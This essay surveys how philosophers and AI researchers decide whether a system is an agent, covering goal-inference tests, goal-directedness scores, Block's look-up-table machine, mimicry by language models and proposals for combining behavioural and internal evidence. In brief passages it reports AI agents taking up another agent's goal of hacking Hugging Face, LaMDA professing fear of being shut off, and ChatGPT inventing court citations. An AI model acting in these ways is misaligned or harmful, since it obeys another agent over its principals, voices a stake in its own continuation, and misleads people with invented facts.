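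The odds depend on how limited the devices are. A device that could sense a distant balloon would have explained the straight path too. In principle, Orseau and colleagues would include every device that a computer program could describe, and give shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs calculate what an agent with a given goal would do and then do it, so the devices would include an imitation of every agent. Further observation could then not raise the odds for the agent above a limit set by the extra length of such a program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that need a lot of computation. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

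### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would perfectly serve the goal of stopping the water, but it would not behave differently if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

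Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.30. If the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese, and has had time to learn about the change, should start going left.

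The experimenter can also leave the cheese alone and change the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75 per cent of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese should now set off *away* from where the cheese usually is, which a fixed habit of heading towards cheese would never produce. The experimenter could test the light-seeker in the same way by reversing its steering. If it follows the rule "turn towards the brighter side", it will keep steering away from the light, whereas something that pursues the light might eventually learn to steer the other way.

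The thermostat fails this test. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say much the same about most programs that learn from rewards, because these programs no longer adapt once training is over. A bacterium that keeps swimming towards a chemical it can't digest would presumably be in the same position, with evolution in place of the designers.

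This definition does not require an agent to resemble a human, but it does require the agent to find out that the consequences have changed. An experimenter can tell a person about the change, but with an unfamiliar system she may not know how to convey it or how long to wait for a response. If the system carries on as before, it may be a device, or it may be an agent that learns slowly or has not noticed. It is less clear how the definition applies to a language model, because its internal settings usually stay fixed after training, like those of the finished programs, but it may well respond if an experimenter describes the change in words.

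### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. They start with a possible goal, such as getting cheese. For every level of success that a system could have, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that they assume as little as possible beyond the goal. Then they take whichever of these models best predicts the system and compare it with pure guessing. For a single choice *D* among *n* options in circumstances *S*, the score is

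MEG = max E[log π\*(D | S) − log(1/*n*)],

where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The average E is over what the system really does, and the maximum is over the models π\*.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, with two directions to choose from, scores

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores zero. One that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always goes away from it. The equal scores suit an investigator who only wants to know whether the mouse is an agent, since avoiding cheese is also a goal.

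By the same calculation, the light-seeker scores 0.37 for each move, whether the light is always on the right or on each side half the time. Something that merely drifts right also scores 0.37 in the first case, but it scores zero in the second. The score therefore depends on how varied the situations are as well as on the system.

The score also depends on how difficult the goal is. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four and scored the best possible behaviour each time. The score fell as the target grew, because success is weaker evidence of deliberate effort when many ways of behaving would succeed. The score stayed higher when an algorithm searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour. The best route led to the nearest target squares, so the behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those. The algorithm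 could therefore detect goal-directed behaviour even though the goal it found was slightly wrong.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several problem cases, including a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, so it scores zero whether it searches hard or wanders about. They consider this too permissive, because zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so every way of behaving counts as equally directed at cheese. But an investigator would more naturally read a zero as a lack of evidence. She might then overlook a mouse that badly wants cheese, because it gets no credit for searching.

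They also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. This matters more to somebody who needs to know exactly what the goal is than to somebody who only needs to know whether there is one. A case with two mice is more troublesome. If each watches the other and wants to reach the cheese first, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

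Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues already concede part of this, warning that the score depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses and that a system with a low score may still have goals.

### Goals that nobody listed

An investigator can compare only the goals she has thought of. Suppose she is watching something that seeks damp places, and that the damp places are unrelated to where the light is. Nine of its ten moves are towards the damp, and five of the ten happen to be towards the light. Suppose also that "seeks light" is the only goal on her list. The probability of the moves is 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.000006, under "seeks light" and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under "moves at random". The evidence therefore favours random movement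 over light-seeking by about 165 to one.

If she adds "seeks damp" to the list and gives both goals equal weight, the same ten moves favour a goal over random movement by about 20 to one. Her first verdict went against the thing because she had not thought of damp.

With a longer list of goals, she needs more evidence, because some goals will fit by luck. If she spreads her prior evenly over a hundred goals, and the other 98 have nothing to do with how the thing moves, the odds in favour of a goal drop to about 1.4 to one on average. Another ten moves with the same pattern would raise them to about 17 to one. So she can allow for unfamiliar goals by watching for longer, but her list still has to include the right one.

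Orseau and colleagues found a similar problem with agents that change goals. On one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. When they assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. When they allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the odds were about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. A test can therefore give overwhelming odds for the wrong answer if it assumes too narrow a range of behaviour for agents.

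Some newer tests for AI systems assume that goals are stable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. The procedure scores purpose partly by whether a system keeps to its goal when instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to redirect it. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect scores at one of the lowest levels. The procedure is meant to help manage the risks of AI systems, and a system that is hard to redirect may well need more oversight. But it would be unfair to anyone who is easily persuaded if it were used to test whether something is an agent at all.

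*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes criteria for when the intentional stance is useful for language-model agents. To be ascribed beliefs, an agent must handle its context and the history of the interaction well. To be ascribed desires, it must be good at revising what it does during a session. If an agent scores low, the stance is supposed to predict little of its behaviour. That may be true of language models, but it isn't true in general. The light-seeker never revises anything, yet "it wants the light" predicts its moves very well.

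### Wanting the dark

The light-seeker might actually want darkness and be terrible at finding it. This sounds like a joke, but it illustrates a serious result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of two things. The reward function *R* specifies how good each action is in each situation. The planner *p* turns those rewards into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. If π is what the person does, then

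*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer sees only the behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. This is because one can always choose a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the behaviour regardless. More observation would not help, since they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

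Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Two very simple explanations fit any behaviour: the person has no preferences and just behaves that way, or she values doing exactly what she does. A realistic account of her tastes and biases would be more complicated than either. It would also be about as complicated as an account in which all her preferences are reversed and she plans in exactly the wrong way. These claims about simplicity are less rigorous than the first proof, because they depend on what counts as a reasonable language for writing the explanations down.

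The hypothesis that a thing wants light and succeeds nine times in ten predicts the same moves as the hypothesis that it wants darkness and fails nine times in ten, wherever the investigator puts the lamp. This doesn't matter if she only wants to know whether the thing is an agent, because it is an agent under both hypotheses. The planner that ignores rewards is a bigger problem. It is effectively a device, and it fits the behaviour perfectly, so she cannot choose between an agent and a device without assuming something about how agents turn their goals into actions.

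Orseau and colleagues assume that agents mostly choose the best action and otherwise make random mistakes. But people also forget things, hold false beliefs and plan badly in systematic ways. We can usually still tell what another person wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about one another that nobody could learn from behaviour alone. Those assumptions work between people, but an investigator who relies on them to interpret an unfamiliar system is again using humans as the reference, even though she never compares its movements with theirs.

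### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can decide whether a system is an agent without first making certain choices. They take their four conditions for agency largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each requires its own choice. An observer has to decide where the system ends, for instance whether a stick in someone's hand is part of the agent, and which causal variables determine whether the system is the source of its actions. The observer also needs a standard for which goals are meaningful. Without one, a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees would count as having the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock would count as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Finally, the observer has to decide what counts as adapting, because a rule that never changes may still give different outputs for different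 inputs.

Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a reference frame, and say that a thermostat may be an agent in one frame but not in another. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat is consistent with this, because whether they count it as an agent depends on whether the boundary includes its designers. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that a living thing sets its own standard by keeping itself alive, so the observer doesn't have to choose one, but treating self-maintenance as the standard that matters is also a choice.

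Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. The objection isn't decisive, because speed also depends on a frame of reference, and a car's speed isn't a matter of opinion once two people have agreed on a frame. However, physicists have rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has similar rules for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, and that they have neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

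They suggest that usefulness for prediction or explanation, as in Dennett's intentional stance, might be a way to choose between frames. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers the stance increasingly useful for AI agents, though it treats defining goals and beliefs mathematically as unfinished work. It refers to an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after another AI agent supplied that goal. Trying to predict such an attack from the models' internal numbers would be hopeless. But an observer could usefully ascribe the goal to each program, to the whole group or to the agent that supplied it, so usefulness doesn't settle how many agents there were or where to draw their boundaries.

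### Fitting in with other agents

In the 1990s, computer scientists who could not agree on a definition of an agent proposed a different behavioural test. *Multiagent treatment of agenthood* (2010) explains the basic idea that an agent is something that can function as part of a system of several agents. In one version, the investigator adds the candidate to a system that already contains supposed agents and checks whether the system changes substantially. It doesn't count if the others only run more slowly because they share a computer with the candidate.

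The candidate does not have to behave like the others, and may be useful to them because it behaves differently. But the investigator still needs some supposed agents to start from, and the candidate has to affect them in a way she can recognise, so an agent that kept to itself would fail. The test might also pass things that are not agents, such as a shared noticeboard, which could change how a group of agents works together without doing anything itself.

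### How much of the bias remains

Goal-based tests largely avoid the bias that Wong complained of. A very slow light-seeker with no language and an odd way of moving can do as well as a person if its behaviour changes appropriately when the light changes.

A narrower bias remains against agents whose goals change often, are very easy to achieve, or have not occurred to the investigator, and against agents that make systematic mistakes of an unfamiliar kind. The investigator can reduce some of these problems. For example, if she later thinks of damp as a possible goal, she can add it to her list and reassess the moves she has already recorded. A judge in Turing's game, who has to say which player is human, cannot do this.

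These methods are less good at preventing over-attribution, as the thermostat shows. Wong would withdraw an ascription of agency if nothing inside the system could plausibly support it. The methods also require some observable behaviour, so they would miss the patient who imagined playing tennis in the scanner.

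## Evidence from inside the system, and the problem of imitation

Wong objects that comparing a system with known agents is too strict a test, because agents that behave differently will fail it. Other philosophers have objected that the test is too easy, because something quite unlike an agent could match an agent's behaviour. If they are right, an investigator has to find out how a system produces its behaviour, which requires some idea of what to look for inside it.

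### A machine with every answer stored

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that could pass the Turing test but, in Block's view, "has the intelligence of a toaster". Block first made the test as demanding as he could. Human judges may reject an intelligent machine for sounding like a machine or accept a mindless one that fools them, so he replaced the judge with a standard for what counts as a sensible reply. He also required the machine to be able to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say, even if no one ever says it.

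A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and records the ones in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

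Nobody could build this machine. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test contains 100 of them, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A more economical version stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. On the same assumptions she has 50 turns, so this version still needs 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Block answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence simply consists in the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The example has less force against someone who treats good conversation as evidence of intelligence, since nobody chatting to a stranger needs to worry about a tape larger than the universe.

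Block thought that all the intelligence in the machine's replies belonged to its programmers. He compared the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible answers that someone else thought of. But the person at the other end of a radio hears the question, while the programmers finished their work before anyone asked one. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, and not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. To defend this claim, a critic has to find a difference between the machine's behaviour and an intelligent speaker's that the programmers could not have removed by recording better conversations.

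The same trick works for movement. Block imagined Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible sequences of these pictures in an hour is finite, so programmers could in principle store a movement for each one. A robot built like this would pass the tests for goals as well as the tests of resemblance. If an investigator moved the light or reversed the robot's steering, the robot would have a recorded response for that situation.

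Block was writing about intelligence, and his conclusion only partly applies to agency. The robot never forms or revises an expectation, so it lacks several of the capacities that Chai and Railton list. Most people would probably say that the programmers acted and the robot carried out their instructions. But a bacterium also runs on a mechanism that was in place before it met any particular situation, in its case because of natural selection. Anyone who counts the bacterium as an agent and the robot as a tool needs a further reason, such as that the bacterium keeps itself alive.

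### Behaviour learned from people

Large language models raise a more practical version of this worry, because they learn from an enormous record of what people have said. In an essay carried by YFile (2023), York University's news site, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call it the "gaming problem". They are writing about sentience, the capacity to feel, and they discuss the engineer Blake Lemoine, who leaked conversations in which Google's language model LaMDA generated statements professing a deep fear of being turned off. Such statements from a person would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA learned from text full of believable descriptions of feelings, and its designers built it to produce what a human might say. It could therefore have produced those words whether or not it felt anything, and without any intention to deceive.

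Giving the system a body doesn't solve the problem of imitation. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors, which registers pressure and makes the facial expression typical of a person in pain. Andrews and Birch contrast such machines with animals such as the octopus, which tends its wound without having studied human records to learn what people find convincing. Birch makes the same point about mice in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*.

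Andrews and Birch hold that a marker offers no evidence once a system can game it. Strictly, that is true only if an imitator without feelings would display the marker as often as a being that has them. When a language model talks about its feelings, the two rates are probably close enough that the claim is nearly right.

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that if we met aliens with sophisticated behaviour, we should assume they were conscious, because otherwise humans would be implausibly lucky to be conscious when similar beings elsewhere were not. They don't extend this assumption to "consciousness mimics", which are designed to have the superficial features that we associate with consciousness. In a shorter presentation, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say it is reasonable to be more cautious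 about a robot than about an alien, even if they behave equally intelligently. They add that the mimicry argument doesn't apply to AI that is not built on mimicry.

The objection to the robot is not based on its material. A follow-up, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argues that the universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, that these species are made of substantially different materials, and that some of these different kinds are conscious.

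The contrast between aliens and mimics almost reverses the Turing test when it is applied to agency. Aliens who steered a ship between the stars would get credit for agency even though nobody could mistake them for people. A chatbot that sounds exactly like a student would get less credit, because somebody made it sound that way. Judging agency this way helps the unusual agents Wong is worried about.

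Imitation weakens some evidence of agency more than other evidence. Saying "I'll look into that" is as easy to copy as saying "I'm afraid", so it is weak evidence that a chatbot intends anything. But agents also get things done. A system can copy how programmers talk about looking for a fault without finding one, but to repair a fault nobody had seen before, it has to do more than copy the appearance of a repair. Such success doesn't prove agency, since calculators also succeed at their tasks, but it is harder to explain as imitation.

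Imitation does not rule out agency either. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. His brilliant play is no evidence that he is good at chess, but he is certainly acting when he carries the moves from board to board. We know that because we know Jones is a person. With an unfamiliar imitator, we would need some other reason to think it was acting.

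### What an agent might need inside

Andrews and Birch conclude that investigators should look for deep architectural features, such as kinds of computation, that a system cannot game. But there is little agreement about which features those are for agency. The rival theories that Wong surveys have very different criteria.

Many philosophers of action look for reasons as evidence of agency. Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the person doing it can say, from her own point of view, why she is doing it. On this view, as on the standard theory, an agent needs the faculty of reason, which some philosophers have thought requires language. This requirement excludes infants and dogs, but a chatbot can easily appear to meet it, since it will offer a reason for almost anything.

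Physiologists look for central control. They distinguish reflexes, which are inflexible and run through the outlying parts of the nervous system, from actions, which are flexible and controlled by its centre. Burge extends a similar idea to single cells. But a slime mould has no obvious centre, and neither does List and Pettit's charity board, whose decision comes from a voting rule. An investigator who requires a centre rules out both before considering what they do.

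A third school looks for life, or something very like it. Its members follow the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela in holding that a system's goals are its own only if they help to keep the system going. The definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues belongs to this school. Bacteria do well on this requirement, but current software fails it no matter how it behaves.

Macrine argues that life and agency seem to belong together because, until recently, everything that could hold a long, fluent and responsive conversation had a living body. Puppets and recordings were only partial exceptions, because a person animated the puppet or had once spoken the recorded words. This explains why chatbots impress even people who know how they work. It doesn't show that an agent must be alive, because two things can occur together throughout human history without one requiring the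 other.

Wong asks whether there are reasons in principle why other architectures could not sustain agency. Defenders who require self-maintenance can answer that nothing ever goes well or badly for a thermostat. An architectural requirement is therefore chauvinist if it excludes real agents, not merely because it excludes something, and people disagree about which candidates are real agents.

Block's argument suggests a more cautious use of evidence from inside a system. He again imagined Martians, this time ones we trade with and whose films we enjoy, and thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked very differently from ours. His objection to the machine with the tape rules out one kind of process but doesn't require any other particular kind. Likewise, an investigator can deny that a look-up table is an agent without insisting that every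 agent has a brain.

Andrews and Birch point out that researchers built the leading theories of consciousness around humans, so nobody can tell which features are necessary and which just happen to be human. They propose studying sentience where it may have evolved independently, in vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in insects and crustaceans. Features shared by all three groups are more likely to be essential.

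This remedy may work less well for agency. If bacteria are agents, agency may have arisen only once, in a common ancestor of all living things, which would leave no independent cases to compare. Agency might have arisen several times if it requires planning, but anyone who chose cases on that basis would already have decided what agency requires.

### When a look inside changes the verdict

Wong maintains that we would stop attributing agency to a system if we discovered that its architecture gave no plausible grounds for doing so, even if it had met strict behavioural criteria. Some cases support him. If an apparently purposeful robot turned out to be under remote control, we would credit its behaviour to the person at the controls instead. If it turned out to contain Block's tape, most of us would credit the programmers. In both cases, we would have found an explanation of the behaviour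 that doesn't require the robot to be an agent.

The Martians are different. Their minds work in an unfamiliar way, but nothing we found explains their behaviour away, so we would have no good reason to take back what we had said about them. The same is true of people. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, but this mistake gave him no reason to doubt that his neighbours were agents. If neuroscientists announced tomorrow that the human brain has no central controller, we would give up the theory that agents need one. Block admitted that he was not sure what he would say about human intelligence if people turned out to work like his machine.

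So Wong is right about an investigator who finds a mechanism that explains away the appearance of agency, but much less clearly right about one who just fails to find a mechanism she recognises. His phrase "no plausible architectural grounds" covers both cases, and what seems plausible to us depends on the agents we have already studied. If failing to recognise a mechanism is enough to withdraw the attribution of agency, this later stage has the same bias he complains of in behavioural tests.

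### Recent proposals

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that today's language models are not agents, however they behave, because norms cannot govern them. A rule might forbid a particular output, whereas a norm such as "don't assert things without evidence" also applies to situations that nobody foresaw. On this account, an agent must treat crossing some boundaries as forbidden, rather than as a drawback to weigh against benefits. It must also stop when it detects that it is about to cross one, even if continuing has the highest expected value. In Sarma's example, an aeroplane's instruments contradict each other during a storm, and the autopilot keeps calculating while the human pilot feels alarm and breaks off.

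Sarma thinks the usual training of language models makes this impossible. People rank a model's outputs, a second model turns the rankings into a single score, and training adjusts the language model to raise the score. Accuracy, politeness and safety all go into that score, so the system can always trade one for another. If it refuses a request, the refusal is just the output that training favoured.

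The argument depends on a doubtful step from how developers train a model to how the finished model works. Sarma claims that maximising an objective determines everything that happens inside the model. But a finished model does not normally calculate its score as it answers, and training may have left it with processes that do something other than maximise that score. Natural selection also favours whatever raises something close to a single quantity, reproductive success, yet it produced pilots who break off. Sarma says that language models consist entirely of optimisation, while people only use it. Establishing that difference would require examining the models themselves as well as their training.

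Sarma's standard is also very high. It distinguishes sharply between agents and instruments, and a sponge larva would surely count as an instrument, and a newborn baby perhaps would too. As a general account of agency, the standard is open to Wong's charge. It is more convincing as an account of what we should rely on for professional judgement, which is Sarma's practical concern. One of Sarma's examples is a court case in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

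Wong draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of training. He suggests that reinforcement learning appears to give a system goals of its own in some sense, because it adjusts outputs according to how well they earn a reward. Having such goals would count in favour of agency.

Kagan and colleagues propose only a necessary condition, and they base it on how a system processes information. In their simplest class, the output *R* is just the input *I*, scaled by some factor α, with a little noise ε:

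*R*(*t*) = α(*t*)*I*(*t*) + ε(*t*).

They put simple reflexes here. In the second class, the system transforms its input in a way that nobody could undo from the output, but the transformation T stays the same:

*R*(*t*) = T[*I*(*t*)] + ε(*t*).

An electronic filter that smooths a signal works like this. Blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing, may work this way too. In the third class, what the system has done before changes the transformation itself. Kagan and colleagues hold that only systems in this class can be agents, though belonging to it is not enough.

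The condition applies to cells and computer chips alike, and it seems to exclude Block's machine, which always follows the same recorded conversations. But it is hard to tell a change in a system's rules from a change in its state, since the second class already allows for memory. A language model's settings stay fixed after training, so one can describe a whole conversation as the same rule applied to a growing input, which would put the model in the second class. But one can describe the bacterium in the same way, by treating the methyl groups on its receptors as part of its state. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, but their classes seem to depend on what the observer counts as part of the state.

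Chai and Railton describe an agent's architecture by what it enables the system to do. They introduce agency as a capacity but later use the word for a kind of process, and they call a system an agent if its internal architecture can carry out that process. In this process, their seven capacities work together so that the system can pursue a goal over time as circumstances change. Many different mechanisms could do this, and a system can have more of one capacity and less of another, so the account rules out very little in advance.

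Chai and Railton's account also shows why the model alone may be the wrong thing to examine. They describe early versions of ChatGPT as only reacting to prompts. But an agent built on GPT-4, when asked for a cinema ticket, might look up the showings, read reviews, consider what the person usually likes and buy the ticket. The software around the language model lets the system gather information and act on it. The account lacks a precise way to tell whether a system really represents its surroundings or forms expectations, or only behaves as if it did.

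Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, doubt that agency is inside the system. They hold that it comes from social interaction and accountability, and can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They also warn that companies have an incentive to present their models as agents, because this shifts blame for what the models do away from the companies. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the label. But a dog can dig up a garden without being accountable for it, so being accountable for an action seems different from being able to do it.

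### The same standard for machines and people

We credit other people with minds without inspecting their brains. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argue that we should treat machines the same way. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that we assess other humans by inference "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates. Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists their levels of evidence from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert work in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think that the best language models have already reached the first two.

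Their conclusion is about intelligence. They accept that present models do not form independent goals or start anything unprompted, and compare them with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thought they had dismissed too quickly the idea that general intelligence requires agency. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes them for sliding from general intelligence to "artificial general intelligence", and finds more fault with their question than with their argument. Still, someone could use the same appeal to equal treatment to argue that models have agency.

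*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) makes a stronger version of the argument, using a hypothetical machine that no interaction could distinguish from a person. Anyone who still treated the two differently would have to appeal to something outside the interaction, which the paper considers a metaphysical commitment. Anyone who suspended judgement about the machine should also suspend it about other people.

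In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a good reply to the charge of bias. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations and that the shop may stock some, a glance is no longer enough. Her doubt isn't prejudice, because she is using everything she knows. Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon-based alien, which presumably evolved, than a computer built by a team of engineers. The argument from perfect mimicry requires something outside the interaction, and a system's history meets that requirement, but it is ordinary evidence, not metaphysics.

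We don't take an actor's tears as proof of grief, and we give a student less credit for her answers if she has already seen the exam paper. Treating machines and people equally is therefore a reason to discount imitation by machines.

Children also learn to speak partly by imitation, so a history of imitation alone cannot disqualify a system. But a child wants milk before she can ask for it, and she learns the word partly by getting the milk. The first stage of training rewards a language model for predicting text, whatever the text is about. The appeal to equal treatment fails for behaviour that training rewarded because it resembles ours.

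Behaving like a known agent is more persuasive evidence of agency when training rewarded results rather than imitation. A model that learns to repair programs by trial and error, and is rewarded only when the programs pass their tests, is not rewarded for seeming human. Developers now often use both kinds of training on the same model. These models seem to be in a similar position to what Pober and Schwitzgebel describe as an intermediate case, in which mimics begin to evolve independently of the species they imitate.

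### Why ChatGPT left researchers unconvinced

Wong wanted to explain why many researchers still doubted that ChatGPT was intelligent or an agent, although people often could not tell GPT-4 from a human. Some earlier chatbots had done well in Turing-test contests through tricks their programmers had written, so a pass did not impress researchers much. Wong thought this objection did not apply to ChatGPT, because its conversation was too robust. He put more weight on its poor results on narrower tests, including the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He also thought researchers would remain sceptical as long as they did not understand how its architecture produced its behaviour.

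Later models have done much better than earlier ones on the original ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They have also done much better on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, instead uses small interactive environments, and the solver has to discover how each one works by trying things out.

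Wong's reason based on puzzles is therefore much weaker now. Anyone who denied that the best systems were agents because they failed such tests would have had to reconsider as the scores rose, even though higher scores don't show whether those systems act. Dogs would fail all three versions. The puzzles are better evidence about reasoning, which Wong used to judge whether ChatGPT is an agent. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing agency itself because the solver has to explore.

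Wong was troubled that ChatGPT conversed fluently but was weak on narrower tasks. That mismatch is now much smaller, which removes a reason to doubt that such a system acts but doesn't prove that it does.

The gaming problem is a new form of Wong's worry about tricks. Wong was thinking of tricks that programmers write by hand, but the problem arises even without them, because a model can learn from human text what people find convincing. GPT-4.5's results with and without a persona suggest that this kind of learning has a large effect on whether judges take the model for human.

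Of Wong's reasons, researchers' lack of understanding has probably changed least. He observed that they knew how developers trained these systems but not quite how the training produced the systems' abilities. He and Sarma can read the same training method, one as evidence for agency and the other as evidence against it, which suggests that knowing the method isn't enough to determine what happens inside the systems.

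### Combining the evidence

Wong proposes that future research should combine evidence about behaviour, the specific capacities behind it, and architecture, while allowing that AI agency may look very different from any we know. Each kind of evidence can make up for a weakness in another. Looking inside a system can expose a clever imitation. It can also reveal agency that behaviour doesn't show, as brain scans did in patients who gave no outward response. Behaviour can draw attention to an agent with an unfamiliar architecture, and tests of specific capacities can show whether a general impression of competence is accurate.

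He doesn't say what to do when the three disagree. If a candidate has to satisfy all of them, the combined test is stricter than any one alone. An unusual agent with a 70 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would have about a 34 per cent chance of meeting all three. If satisfying any one is enough, fewer agents will fail, but more simple systems such as thermostats will pass.

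It seems better to let each finding raise or lower the probability that a system is an agent. Suppose an investigator begins at 0.5, and the system then succeeds at unfamiliar tasks in a way she considers four times as likely from an agent as from a non-agent. Her probability rises to 0.8. She then examines the system's internals. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on how she reacts to what she finds there.

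| What she finds inside | How much likelier she thinks this is in a non-agent | Probability of agency afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A stored response for every situation | 1,000 times | 0.004 |
| An organisation nobody has seen before | 1.5 times | 0.73 |
| The same unfamiliar organisation, if she distrusts anything unlike a brain | 10 times | 0.29 |

The look-up table is decisive whatever she thinks about brains, but the unfamiliar organisation is not. The difference between 0.73 and 0.29 comes entirely from her own estimate of how often agents are built that way. Nobody can measure that frequency, just as nobody can measure the pass rates of unusual agents. Combining the two approaches can therefore move Wong's bias from judgements about the system's behaviour to judgements about its insides, without removing it.

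She can reduce it by using the behaviour to decide what to look for. If the light-seeker goes round a barrier that hides the lamp, she can look inside it for a part that tracks the lamp's position. She might then alter that part and see whether the light-seeker heads for the wrong place. If it does, she has an internal basis for saying that it was looking for the light, even if the part is nothing like a neuron. She would find no such part in Block's robot, only the tape.
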